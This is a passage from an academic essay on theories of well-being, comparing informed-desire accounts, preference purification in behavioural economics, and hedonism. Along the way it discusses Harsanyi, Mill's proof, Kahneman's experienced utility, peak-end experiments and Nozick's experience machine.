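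Peter Railton's version addresses a different problem: a fully informed person may have little in common with her former self. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. It would be strange to conclude that proving them is good for the labourer. Railton therefore held that a person's good is what he would "want himself to want, or to pursue" if he contemplated his present situation while fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances, and free of errors in thinking and in the choice of means. The informed self acts as an adviser, who may have acquired a taste for expensive wine but still not recommend it to someone who couldn't tell it from the cheap kind.

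It is less clear how the adviser should decide what to recommend. Shemmer points out that if the adviser wanted leisure for himself and hard labour for his uninformed self, we would conclude that he was malicious, not that the labour was good for his uninformed self. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which the theory was supposed to define. Shemmer also describes an adviser who has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require, and who now wants his uninformed self to convert as well. It is hard to see why this desire alone would make conversion good for his uninformed self.

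*Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) gives Harsanyi's version, which needs no adviser. It defines a person's true preferences as those he would have if he had all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. James Griffin objected that someone who now dislikes caviar would love it after training his palate, so an informed-desire theory seems to recommend caviar to him today. Harsanyi answers by including acquired tastes in the description of outcomes. He treats "caviar with a trained palate" and "caviar with an untrained palate" as different outcomes, and the man's informed preferences rank only the first highly.

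In the 1977 essay, Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that a person with ill will toward others is still a member of the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality should not count when we add up what everyone wants.

### Where Harsanyi came to rest

In a later paper for the research institute UNU-WIDER, Harsanyi compared two accounts of utility, one based on happiness and the other on preference, and chose preference. He argued that people want real success and real affection, and would not settle for a convincing illusion of them. Their pleasures also often depend on their desires. Fans, for example, enjoy a victory because they wanted their team to win.

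Harsanyi now spoke of "informed" preferences instead of "true" ones, because he defined them by what a person would prefer with better information. For welfare economics and ethics, he took a person's utility to be how far her life, as it is and as she can reasonably expect it to go, satisfies her present informed preferences. He thought that counting only present preferences avoided Brandt's worry about desires that change. This restriction settles which preferences count at a given time, but the same life can still have different utilities at different ages.

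Harsanyi also kept to his view that only a person's own preferences can show that he has chosen badly for himself. Suppose Peter could become either a mathematician or a historian, and chooses history. An observer may tell him that he has misjudged his talents or his chances of getting a job. But if Peter has no desire to be guided by the intrinsic value of the two subjects, Harsanyi doesn't see how anyone could show that he ought to have chosen mathematics because it is more valuable.

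Harsanyi now widened his exclusion of antisocial preferences to cover all "external" preferences, which are about other people's lives rather than one's own. Leaving these out of social utility would solve the problem of Iago and Desdemona, because only Desdemona's appetite for cake would count, and her concern for fairness could no longer shrink her slice.

### The adviser who has lived every life

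Full information about a life includes what it is like to live it, but some lives can be experienced only by someone who lacks the knowledge that other lives require. Sobel made this point in 1994 with the example of first kisses. To compare all the first kisses a person might have, her informed self would have to experience each of them. But after the first, she could no longer experience a kiss as someone who had never kissed anyone.

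Connie Rosati made a similar argument about whole lives in 1995. Kurt Norlin, who reviewed her paper that year, explains it with two choices. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes either way, but someone deciding whether to live in close sympathy with other people or stay stubbornly blind to their feelings is also deciding which sensibilities to have. To appreciate either life fully, she would have to be the sort of person who leads it. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that she would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

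A defender might let the adviser live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next. But she must remember them all at the end to compare them, which again raises the question of whose character she judges from. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He suggests requiring only as much information as the person herself can take in.

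This seems the sensible reply, but it creates a problem for anyone who hoped to turn corrected preferences into a utility function, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms require a complete ranking. If the woman can grasp what teaching and law would be like, but can't grasp both a life of deep religious faith and a life without any, her informed preferences may not rank the last two, in which case no single scale will cover all the lives open to her.

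Information can also change a desire without improving it. Allan Gibbard suggested that someone who vividly pictured what was happening in other people's digestive tracts might not want to eat with them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden 2016) describes an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen that shows the effect of vividness in ordinary life. Workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Whatever the delivery time, those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry and so imagine hunger more vividly, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch.

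Brandt could reply that hunger passes, and that his procedure calls for repeated reflection, including reflection after a meal. That answers the snack example. The digestive tract example is harder for him to answer, because what the diner pictures is true, and her disgust might grow each time she pictures it.

### Why correct desires at all

Even if these difficulties have answers, a desire theorist still needs a reason to correct anybody's desires. David Enoch raised this problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). A new battery can make a watch more accurate only because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if a woman's desires are what make things good for her, there seems to be no separate fact about her good for corrected desires to get right. Enoch concluded that informed desires make sense as a guide to value that is already there, but not as its source. He made an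 exception for those who admit that they are revising our ordinary ideas about value.

One obvious reason to ground value in informed desires rather than actual ones is that they give more believable results. Enoch replied that this looks like adjusting the theory until it delivers the answers we already wanted. Sobel doubts that the theory's defenders were doing this, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want that someone trying to rig the results would have picked a more convenient procedure.

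Sobel's main reply is that information gives people a more accurate idea of their options, not of the options' value. In a careful test to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, the organisers might have her clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and change the order. These steps help her respond to the flavours themselves, and the organisers need no opinion about which one she likes best or ought to like. Similarly, a lawyer who wants to teach because she imagines quiet classrooms wants something that teaching won't give her. If desire makes things good, it is natural to look for desires that respond to things as they really are.

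Some desire theorists think desires need less correction. Donald Hubin counts the intrinsic desires a person actually has, and uses information only to find out what will satisfy them. On his view, the lawyer wanted absorbing work all along and was mistaken about where to find it. But people come to value some things only once they know them. Harsanyi describes an engineering student who learns mathematics because he needs it for his calculations and comes to love it for its own sake. He may have had no earlier desire that mathematics fulfils, so Hubin can't easily say that it was good for him all along. Sobel can, provided that a vivid and accurate idea of mathematics would have made him want it for its own sake.

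Sobel's answer to Enoch works only for corrections that help a person see what her options are like. It gives no reason to remove a desire she would keep even if she understood those options.

### The man who counts grass

John Rawls imagined a man who can solve difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If this man knows exactly what friendship, travel and research would be like for him, makes no mistakes in reasoning, and still prefers to count grass, an informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is what is good for him. Rawls accepted this conclusion about his own version of the theory. Cruel desires can also survive correction. A vivid idea of the victim's pain might stop a thoughtless bully, but a sadist wants the victim to feel pain.

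Desire theorists could strengthen the correction until strange and cruel desires disappeared, perhaps by stipulating that the informed self has normal human interests and cares about others. But it is hard to explain why these changes count as corrections. Arthur Ripstein argued that because there are many ways to idealise a person, nobody can choose between them without looking at the results, and that judging the results requires an independent standard. If he is right, desire theorists have to choose between a correction that leaves strange and cruel desires in place and one that relies on a prior view of what is good.

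They can reply that ordinary standards of reasoning are not standards of good. We can tell whether a navigator has miscalculated his position without knowing whether his voyage is worthwhile. Wishful thinking, bad arithmetic and neglect of evidence are faults whether a person's aims are good or bad. Saying that someone reasons well is already an evaluation, as a critic may point out, but it is an evaluation of how they form beliefs and choose means, not of what they want in the end. These standards of reasoning are enough to justify correcting Ron.

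It may be enough to deal with compulsions too. Harsanyi dismisses as "spurious" the preference of a man who washes his hands dozens of times a day for no obvious reason. If the man wishes he could stop and asks a doctor for help, that is good evidence that he prefers not to wash, whatever we think of washing. But Harsanyi puts Rawls's grass-counter in the same class, arguing that the more pointless and incomprehensible a behaviour looks, the more likely it is to come from a psychological disturbance. This is a reasonable rule of thumb for doctors, but Rawls's man doesn't want to stop. If we call him disturbed only because we see no point in his hobby, we are judging him by our own view of what is worth doing, which is what Harsanyi told observers not to do to Peter.

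The sadist's desire doesn't come from a fault in reasoning either. The claim that it is irrational to want another's pain for its own sake is about what is worth wanting, like Broome's claim that some differences between Maurice's holidays can't justify a preference. The claim about sadism might well be true, but a theorist who relies on it no longer derives value from desire alone.

It may be better, then, to correct desires only weakly and accept those that survive. This is easier to do with strange desires than with cruel ones. The grass-counter knows what he is missing and enjoys his days, and it is not obvious how anyone could improve his life. People who pity him often suspect that he is lonely or afraid of failure, which means they doubt that his preference would survive correction. Anyone who is sure that it would, and still thinks his life is going badly, has a standard of good that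 doesn't depend on his desires.

We can separate what is good for the sadist from what we should promote. Burglars often benefit from burglary, and nobody takes that as a reason to help them. A desire theorist can likewise admit that cruelty benefits the sadist and deny that his gain should count when we decide what to do. This is the best way to understand Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences. It is a moral rule about which satisfactions to add up, rather than a correction of the preferences themselves. The rule is plausible, but Harsanyi didn't derive it from the sadist's preferences, however well informed. It also means that the total he wants to maximise is no longer the sum of everyone's well-being, because he leaves out something that, on the desire theory, makes the sadist's life go better.

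### When economists correct choices

Economists face a more ordinary form of the problem. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug first and asked at what prices they would sell it. The choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12, although everyone faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money. If the same student would give either answer depending on how the experimenters put the question, no single ranking fits her choices.

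Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on without them. Hausman called this preference purification. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudging" people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as those people would not make if they paid full attention and had complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their account is very close to a full-information theory, and its purpose is also to improve people's choices without imposing anyone else's values on them.

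Infante and colleagues accept that this sometimes works. If two energy suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely call it a mistake, because the prices rank the options independently of the customer's perceptions. We have no comparable ranking for the mug. The students know everything relevant about it, and we can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Anyone who assumes that each student must still have one consistent valuation, they argue, is picturing a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has offered a psychology for this inner agent, or evidence that it exists.

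Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that purification doesn't need an inner agent if we appeal to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. We can then think of purified preferences as those the person ought to have, rather than as something already inside her.

Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts this way of understanding purified preferences and grants, for the sake of argument, that people ought to satisfy the axioms. She argues that it still doesn't follow that economists can measure people's welfare precisely. One of her examples involves three flats with the same rent.

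| | Size | Commute | Nature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

Someone who always prefers the flat with more advantages will prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. To be consistent, she must change at least one of these preferences, and any one will do. She wants space, a short commute and trees, but she may never have settled how much each is worth relative to the others. In that case rationality requires her to settle it, but neither the axioms nor her desires determine how. Until she does, there may be no fact about which flat is best for her.

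Thoma thinks the same is true of many people's attitudes to risk. In Allais's famous problem, a person first chooses between €250 million for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of €1.25 billion, an 89% chance of €250 million and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. This pattern violates independence if money is all they care about. Such a person could become consistent by being bolder in the first choice or more cautious in the second. Thoma suspects that often nothing in the person's psychology settles whether the bolder or the more cautious attitude is really hers.

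Economists can avoid the fallacy by leaving some pairs of options unranked. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the lower one when the higher one is available. By this rule, the student who gives both answers about the mug ranks it above $2 and below $10, because she would choose that way however the question was worded. For amounts between $3.12 and $7.12, neither the mug nor the money ranks higher.

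The rule also breaks the circle of flats. Suppose the tenant takes C when all three are available. She never takes E when she could have C, and never takes D when she could have E, so C ranks above E and E above D. But she takes D when only C and D are available, and C when all three are, so neither of those two ranks above the other. The ranking therefore has no circle, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, the rule never produces one. But the ranking isn't transitive, because C doesn't rank above D, so no utility function can represent it by giving one flat a higher number exactly when it ranks higher.

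Bernheim and Rangel describe their criterion as the most discerning one that never overrules choice. That is its appeal, but it also makes a consistent mistake look like a clear preference. Ron would ask for drug B every time, so by this criterion he prefers it to drug A. To avoid this, the economist has to set aside choices that rest on an identifiable error, such as a false belief, and so must do some correcting after all. In a separate paper, Bernheim explains that the framework defines welfare directly by choice and not by well-being, so it isn't meant to show that people are better off with what they choose.

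Economists who want a complete ranking have to fill the gaps, and Thoma finds that in practice they often use their own values to do it. Writers on nudging tend to assume that shoppers really prefer the healthier snack, and some methods for removing bias from risky choices impose a neutral attitude to risk. She doesn't think this is always wrong, but she thinks those who do it should say so and leave the choice of values open to democratic control.

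The woman considering the operation may be in the same position. If her answers range from 0.6 to 0.75 depending on how the surgeon words the question, and neither information nor reflection narrows the range, then she clearly prefers to have the operation at a 0.9 chance of success and to refuse it at 0.4. At 0.7 she has no settled preference to discover, so a doctor who records one has made the decision for her.

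## Grounding value in happiness

Even if the woman has no settled preference about the operation at a 0.7 chance of success, she might be happier with one decision than with the other. Hedonists hold that this would determine which is better for her. In their view, a person's well-being consists in how much pleasure her life contains and how little pain, where pleasure includes any enjoyable experience, from a warm bath to the satisfaction of finishing a proof. They therefore think the option that would give her the most pleasure is best for her even if she doesn't want it. On this view, nothing can be good or bad for the shipping company, because it feels nothing.

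Hedonism in this sense is a claim about value. It doesn't imply that people always pursue pleasure, which is a claim about psychology.

Hedonists hold that a utility could measure a person's good only if it measured a feeling. Suppose the woman would enjoy each of her next 20 years twice as much as each of the 20 after that. The first 20 would then contain two thirds of the happiness in all 40, no matter which gambles she would accept. Her fear of operating theatres may raise her utility for 20 certain years from 0.6 to 0.7, but it doesn't make those years happier.

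Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call the weight of an outcome in a person's choices its decision utility, and the pleasure or pain it brings its experienced utility. They imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock and doesn't care which toaster he uses, so the two have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities. His choices don't reflect his pain, and a hedonist would tell him to throw away the toaster that shocks him.

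### Mill's proof

The best-known argument for hedonism comes from John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill began by conceding that nobody can prove a claim about ultimate ends in the ordinary way. We usually show that something is good by showing that it leads to something else we already accept as good, and with ultimate ends there is nothing further to appeal to. But he thought that we can still give reasons for accepting or rejecting such a claim, and that this amounts to proof in "a larger meaning of the word". The argument in his fourth chapter runs roughly as follows:

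1. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it. In the same way, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires her own happiness.
3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all people taken together.
4. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and its parts.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end.

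G. E. Moore attacked the first step in *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means worth desiring, just as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. If people desire something, it follows that they can desire it, but not that they ought to. Moore concluded that Mill had confused "good" with "desired". He called this kind of mistake the naturalistic fallacy and used his open question argument against it in general.

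Moore is right if Mill meant to deduce what is desirable from what people desire. But Mill had just said that no ordinary proof was possible, and he described people's desires as evidence. We can read him as saying that desire is evidence of value in roughly the way that sight is evidence of physical objects. People sometimes see things that aren't there, but we still find out what is there by looking. Similarly, people may sometimes want worthless things, but their desires are still our best guide to what is worth wanting.

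This reading clears Mill of the fallacy but leaves him with an undefended premise, that human desires tend towards what is good. We can check what we see by touching the object or photographing it, but Mill offered no comparable check on desire.

Critics have also objected to the inference from each person's happiness to the general happiness. Mill explained in an 1868 letter that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's and C's are too, then the sum of these goods must be a good. This assumes that different people's happiness can be added.

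The fourth step is the weakest. Mill knew that people want virtue, music and money for their own sake, but he argued that such things can become parts of a person's happiness, and that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same psychological fact. If that is so, the father who died for his life insurance was pursuing his own happiness, because he liked the thought of his sons at college. But he wanted them to go to college, and he could have had years of pleasant thoughts by staying alive. If desire is evidence of value, his desire is evidence that his sons' education is good in itself. Mill's method therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that happiness is a good than to the claim that nothing else is.

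### Adding up moments

If happiness is the standard of value, we need a way to measure how much of it an experience contains. Psychologists in the nineteenth century measured sensations by counting the smallest differences a person could notice. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth, who took Bentham's project literally, proposed measuring pleasure the same way, with every just-noticeable increment counted as equal. On this measure, a concert that peaks at 24 increments above neutral is twice as pleasant at its peak as a bath that peaks at 12.

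To measure a whole experience rather than a single moment, he imagined a machine that plots the intensity of a person's pleasure over time, so that the area under the curve is the quantity of happiness. The unit is a problem because differences that are equally hard to notice may not be equally large. A trained wine taster notices more steps between a dull wine and a fine one than a beginner does, but she doesn't necessarily enjoy the fine one more.

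Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin start with less. They assume only that people can say which of two moments feels better, and can recognise a neutral state that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. They call the level of feeling at a moment its instant utility, and set out three conditions for judging whole episodes:

- Adding a neutral period to an episode doesn't change its total utility.
- Raising instant utility at any point never lowers the total.
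- If an episode has two parts, replacing one part with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

These conditions hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and assigns 0 to the neutral state. The function v is needed because instant utilities so far give only an order. Compare one minute of pain at −8 with two minutes at −5. If v leaves the numbers as they are, the totals are −8 and −10, and the longer episode is worse. If v turns −8 into −64 and −5 into −25, the totals are −64 and −50, and the shorter one is worse.

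A fourth condition removes v. It requires that raising instant utility by the same amount for the same length of time in two episodes leaves their ranking unchanged. A minute's relief from −8 to −7 then counts as much as a minute's relief from −2 to −1, and the total is the area under the curve, as Edgeworth thought.

Unlike a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale, the resulting scale has a real zero. Giving immediate death a utility of 0 was only a convention, whereas a neutral moment is neutral on any hedonic scale, so it makes sense to say that one episode contains twice as much pleasure as another. But this theorem also starts from a ranking, which here requires judgements such as how many minutes of mild pain are as bad as one minute of severe pain. If these judgements come from what people would choose, the scale still depends on preferences.

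The conditions also imply that the order of moments doesn't matter. A life that goes from misery to joy has the same total as one that goes from joy to misery, if both contain the same moments. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that the improving life may well be better. It appeals partly because hope and pleasant memories make many of its moments happier, but Kahneman and colleagues already count those effects in the moments where they occur. Anyone who still prefers the improving life after allowing for those effects values something besides how the moments feel.

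The mathematics does not exclude that. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin say early on that their analysis applies only where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant criterion.

### Choosing more pain

The amnesiac is an invented case, but ordinary people also choose experiences that hurt more. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way, but the hand stayed in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, still unpleasantly cold. Half the students had the short trial first. All the students turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14, and afterwards chose which trial to repeat.

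Of the 32 participants, 22 chose the long trial. Anyone who wanted to suffer as little as possible would have chosen the short one, since the long trial contained all the same pain and more. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial. When the experimenters repeated the study without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose it.

The choice conflicts with hedonism even if we don't know how to trade intensity against duration, because the first two conditions alone imply that adding a wholly unpleasant period can't improve an episode.

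Memory seems to explain this. People tend to judge a past episode by averaging how it felt at its most intense and at its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. For those 21 students, average discomfort was 8.5 after a minute and 4.4 at the end of the long trial. If we take 8.5 as the peak in both trials, the average of peak and end is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that information.

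*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a clinical trial of whether a gentler ending would improve patients' memories of the procedure. The trial randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. Patients in the second group reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 out of 10) and later rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

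Each of these patients had only one procedure, and nobody offered them a choice between the two, so they didn't choose more pain. It also isn't clear that the second group suffered more in total. Their procedures lasted on average less than a minute longer, and their average pain was slightly lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. Over about five years, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the first group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it became significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' medical histories, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors had found.

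Later research supports the pattern, with some limits. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's later judgements, while duration had almost no effect. The average feeling over the episode predicted those judgements about as well as the peak and end did, so memory may distort intensity less than length. The peak-end rule seems weaker for ordinary days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of three national samples in which time-weighted average feeling best predicted how people rated a day, and people largely ignored how the day ended.

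Kahneman and colleagues call the choice of the long trial a mistake. It is hard to disagree, but one need not be a hedonist to agree. People who compare hypothetical records of two such episodes side by side almost always choose the one with less pain, so the students' corrected preferences would probably favour the short trial too. The experiment therefore gives no reason to choose happiness over informed desire as the standard.

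Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asked whether doctors should prolong a patient's pain if she will then judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argued that the experiments create no serious dilemma. A hedonist would add the extra pain only if something later made up for it, such as a less distressing memory or a cancer caught early because the patient returned. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, objects that doctors who secretly do this deprive patients of an informed decision, and that telling them might spoil the effect. If secrecy is wrong even when it leaves the patient happier overall, how she feels is not all that matters morally, though it might still be all that matters to her well-being.

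### What would make people happier and what they would choose

In the cold-water study, people seem to have wanted less pain and failed to get it. In other cases, people choose an option they expect to make them less happy. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. Each respondent considered one or more hypothetical choices, such as between a job paying $80,000 that allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allows 6. For each choice, most respondents said which option would make them happier (or more satisfied with life) and which they would choose.

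The answers agreed 83% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly in one direction, as the Cornell results show.

| First option or second option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More sleep or more income | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 35% | 3% |
| A more sociable college or a more selective one | 22% | 3% |
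| Visiting family or saving the air fare | 12% | 5% |
| An apple or an orange | 3% | 2% |

These percentages leave out students who expected no difference in happiness. If the disagreements came only from careless answers, the two columns should be about equal, as they nearly are for fruit. Expected happiness was still by far the best single predictor of what students would choose. The next best predictors were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family, and social status.

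All the choices were hypothetical. In a follow-up, *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues studied real ones by surveying 561 American medical students who had just submitted their rankings of hospital residencies. The trade-offs between prestige and other features implied by the students' rankings differed substantially from those implied by how happy they expected to be. Their answers about satisfaction with life fit their rankings better than their answers about feeling happy did.

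A hedonist can't explain the disagreements in the table by blaming bad forecasts, because each student's choice is compared with that student's own forecast. A student who expects to be happier following her interests but chooses the practical career isn't choosing what she thinks will make her happiest, whether or not her forecast is right. Bad forecasts are still a good reason not to judge a policy by what people would pay for it. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) describe two common errors: people underestimate how far they will get used to new circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about.

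Some psychologists have treated such reversals as mistakes because they assume that welfare is experienced happiness. Many economists assume that welfare is whatever people choose, which would mean that the happiness question leaves something out. The survey results don't show which assumption is right. Only 7% of the Cornell students said that any such reversals they had made were mistakes, but a hedonist will say that the rest were wrong about what was good for them. Where a student gave up her own happiness for her family's, the hedonist can also say that she made a sacrifice.

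The results are more awkward for Mill. He thought people want purpose or status only as parts of their happiness, yet many students chose options they expected to make them less happy. He could reply that he meant something broader by "happiness" than the surveys measure. But if happiness includes everything people want, his claim that they want only happiness is true by definition.

Hedonists also have a practical difficulty in measuring happiness. Choices are at best indirect evidence of how happy people are, and self-reports are imperfect evidence too. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, found that people substantially misreport how happy they are, and do so more for some experiences than others.

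### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone plugged into it would feel as if she were writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She would choose her experiences in advance and, once inside, would not know they were unreal. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just have the experience of it. If he is right that we have good reason to refuse, something besides experience matters.

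People may refuse for other reasons, though. They may expect the machine to break, think of the children they would leave behind, or simply be attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in 2010 by reversing the case. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along and could stay or return to their real lives. When told nothing about those lives, 46% wanted to stay. Half wanted to stay when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87% did when told that they were in a maximum-security prison.

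If people cared above all about living in reality, many more of them should have wanted to leave. De Brigard concluded that a bias towards the status quo explains much of the resistance to Nozick's machine. Dan Weijers later asked people to advise a stranger in a story where neither option simply continued the stranger's current life. Their answers were almost evenly divided.

These surveys weaken Nozick's argument without establishing hedonism. About half of De Brigard's students would have given up a pleasant life for an unknown one because it was real. Someone who prefers a pleasant illusion to prison may still value reality, but value avoiding prison more. And all these surveys record preferences, which count for or against hedonism only if what people want is evidence of what is good. Anyone who relies on that assumption to support Mill's proof must also accept people's refusals of the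 machine as evidence against hedonism.

A better test of hedonism compares two lives without asking anyone to give up a familiar life or rely on a machine that could break. Suppose two women have the same experiences all their lives. One has a faithful husband and loyal friends, while the other's husband and friends despise her but never let it show. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them, which many people find incredible.

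A hedonist can reply that betrayal usually causes pain in the end, so we learn to recoil from it and still do even in a story where it causes none. That may be true, but it is equally possible that we recoil because we care about being loved.

### Pleasures that seem worthless

Another old objection is that some pleasures seem to have little value however much people enjoy them. In *Ethics* (1912), Moore compared a drunkard who delights in breaking crockery with someone who fully appreciates *King Lear*. If both feel the same amount of pleasure, hedonism seems to imply that their states of mind are equally worth having.

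In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. On his view, one pleasure is better than another if almost everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers it, regardless of any feeling of duty to do so. He thought these people would not give up the higher pleasure for any amount of the lower one.

His answer leaves open why the judges prefer *Lear*. If they prefer it because they enjoy it more, the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity, and the drunkard's pleasure would be the better one if he enjoyed himself enough. If they prefer it for its insight or beauty, they value something other than how pleasant it is. Mill's test also looks much like the informed-desire theory, since it ranks pleasures by what experienced people prefer. He could say that their preferences are only evidence of a difference in the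 pleasures themselves, but he would then have to explain what kind of difference it is.

Without some such distinction, the formula for adding up moments has the strange consequence that a long enough life of mild pleasure is better than a happy human life. In a 1997 book on Mill, Roger Crisp imagined a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived for 77 years, and the life of an oyster that feels only the mildest pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. If each year as the oyster contains a thousandth as much pleasure as an average year of Haydn's, the two lives are equal after 77,000 years, and from then on the oyster's is better. Anyone who accepts the three conditions can avoid this only by giving the oyster's contentment no value. Some hedonists accept the result and attribute its strangeness to our poor grasp of very long times. Others give up the third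 condition, but then they need a new account of how moments combine.

### What makes a feeling a pleasure

All of this assumes that pleasure is a feeling that comes in amounts. The simplest theory is that every pleasant experience shares a distinctive felt quality. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin assume something like this when they say that the quality pleasures share is easy to recognise, and compare it with temperature.

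Many philosophers have looked for this quality and not found it. Eating when hungry, reading a comic novel and lying in the sun don't seem to share a sensation. They may instead be pleasures because of our attitude to them. On this view, which Brandt and Heathwood have defended, an experience is pleasant if the person having it likes it, or wants it for its own sake while it lasts.

Those who believe in a felt quality can reply that it need not be a separate sensation. Red and blue are both colours without having a common ingredient, and different experiences might similarly all feel enjoyable. They can also apply the earlier Euthyphro objection to feelings, since we seem to like a massage because it is pleasant, and it would be odd if it were pleasant only because we liked it.

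If the attitude theory is right, the contrast between happiness and desire largely disappears. Hedonism becomes a desire theory that counts only a person's attitudes to her present experiences. It still excludes desires about the stranger on the train, the father's hopes for his sons and everything else a person wants beyond her own experience. Hedonic value also still differs greatly from decision utility, since enjoying a massage now isn't the same as ranking it above everything else one could be doing. But a hedonist who accepts the attitude theory can no longer say that pleasure is good regardless of anyone's attitude to it.

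A felt-quality theorist can say that, but it has a counterintuitive implication. Some patients with a rare kind of brain damage report that they feel pain and don't mind it at all. If pain is bad because of how it feels, and these patients feel the same thing other people do, then their pain is bad for them even though they are indifferent to it. Most people find it more natural to say that it isn't bad, or that something in the feeling must have changed. A pleasure that someone is indifferent to raises a parallel problem. Railton's thought that a person's good must connect with what could appeal to her counts against calling such a pleasure good for her.

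On either theory, hedonism gives us a standard by which choices can be better or worse, which a utility function alone can't do. But the standard still needs a defense. If people always chose the pleasanter option, that would show only that they want pleasure, and if they often chose something else, hedonists could say that they choose badly. Sidgwick thought Mill's argument failed and relied on reflection instead. When he considered knowledge, beauty and virtue apart from any effect on how conscious beings feel, he could not find them valuable. A person in severe pain may think his view obvious, at least about pain, without studying her own choices. But others have reflected as carefully as Sidgwick and concluded that friendship and knowledge are good in themselves too.

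## A standard of good that does not depend on preference

People who think friendship is good in itself may mean that a man without friends is missing something even if he has never wanted any. If they are right, there is an independent standard of good, by which some things are good, or give people reasons to pursue them, whether or not anyone prefers, chooses or desires them.

Someone who accepts this can still give preferences a large role. Getting what one wants may be one good among others, and what people want may be excellent evidence of what benefits them. Hedonists who take pleasure to be a felt quality accept an independent standard on which pleasure is the only good.

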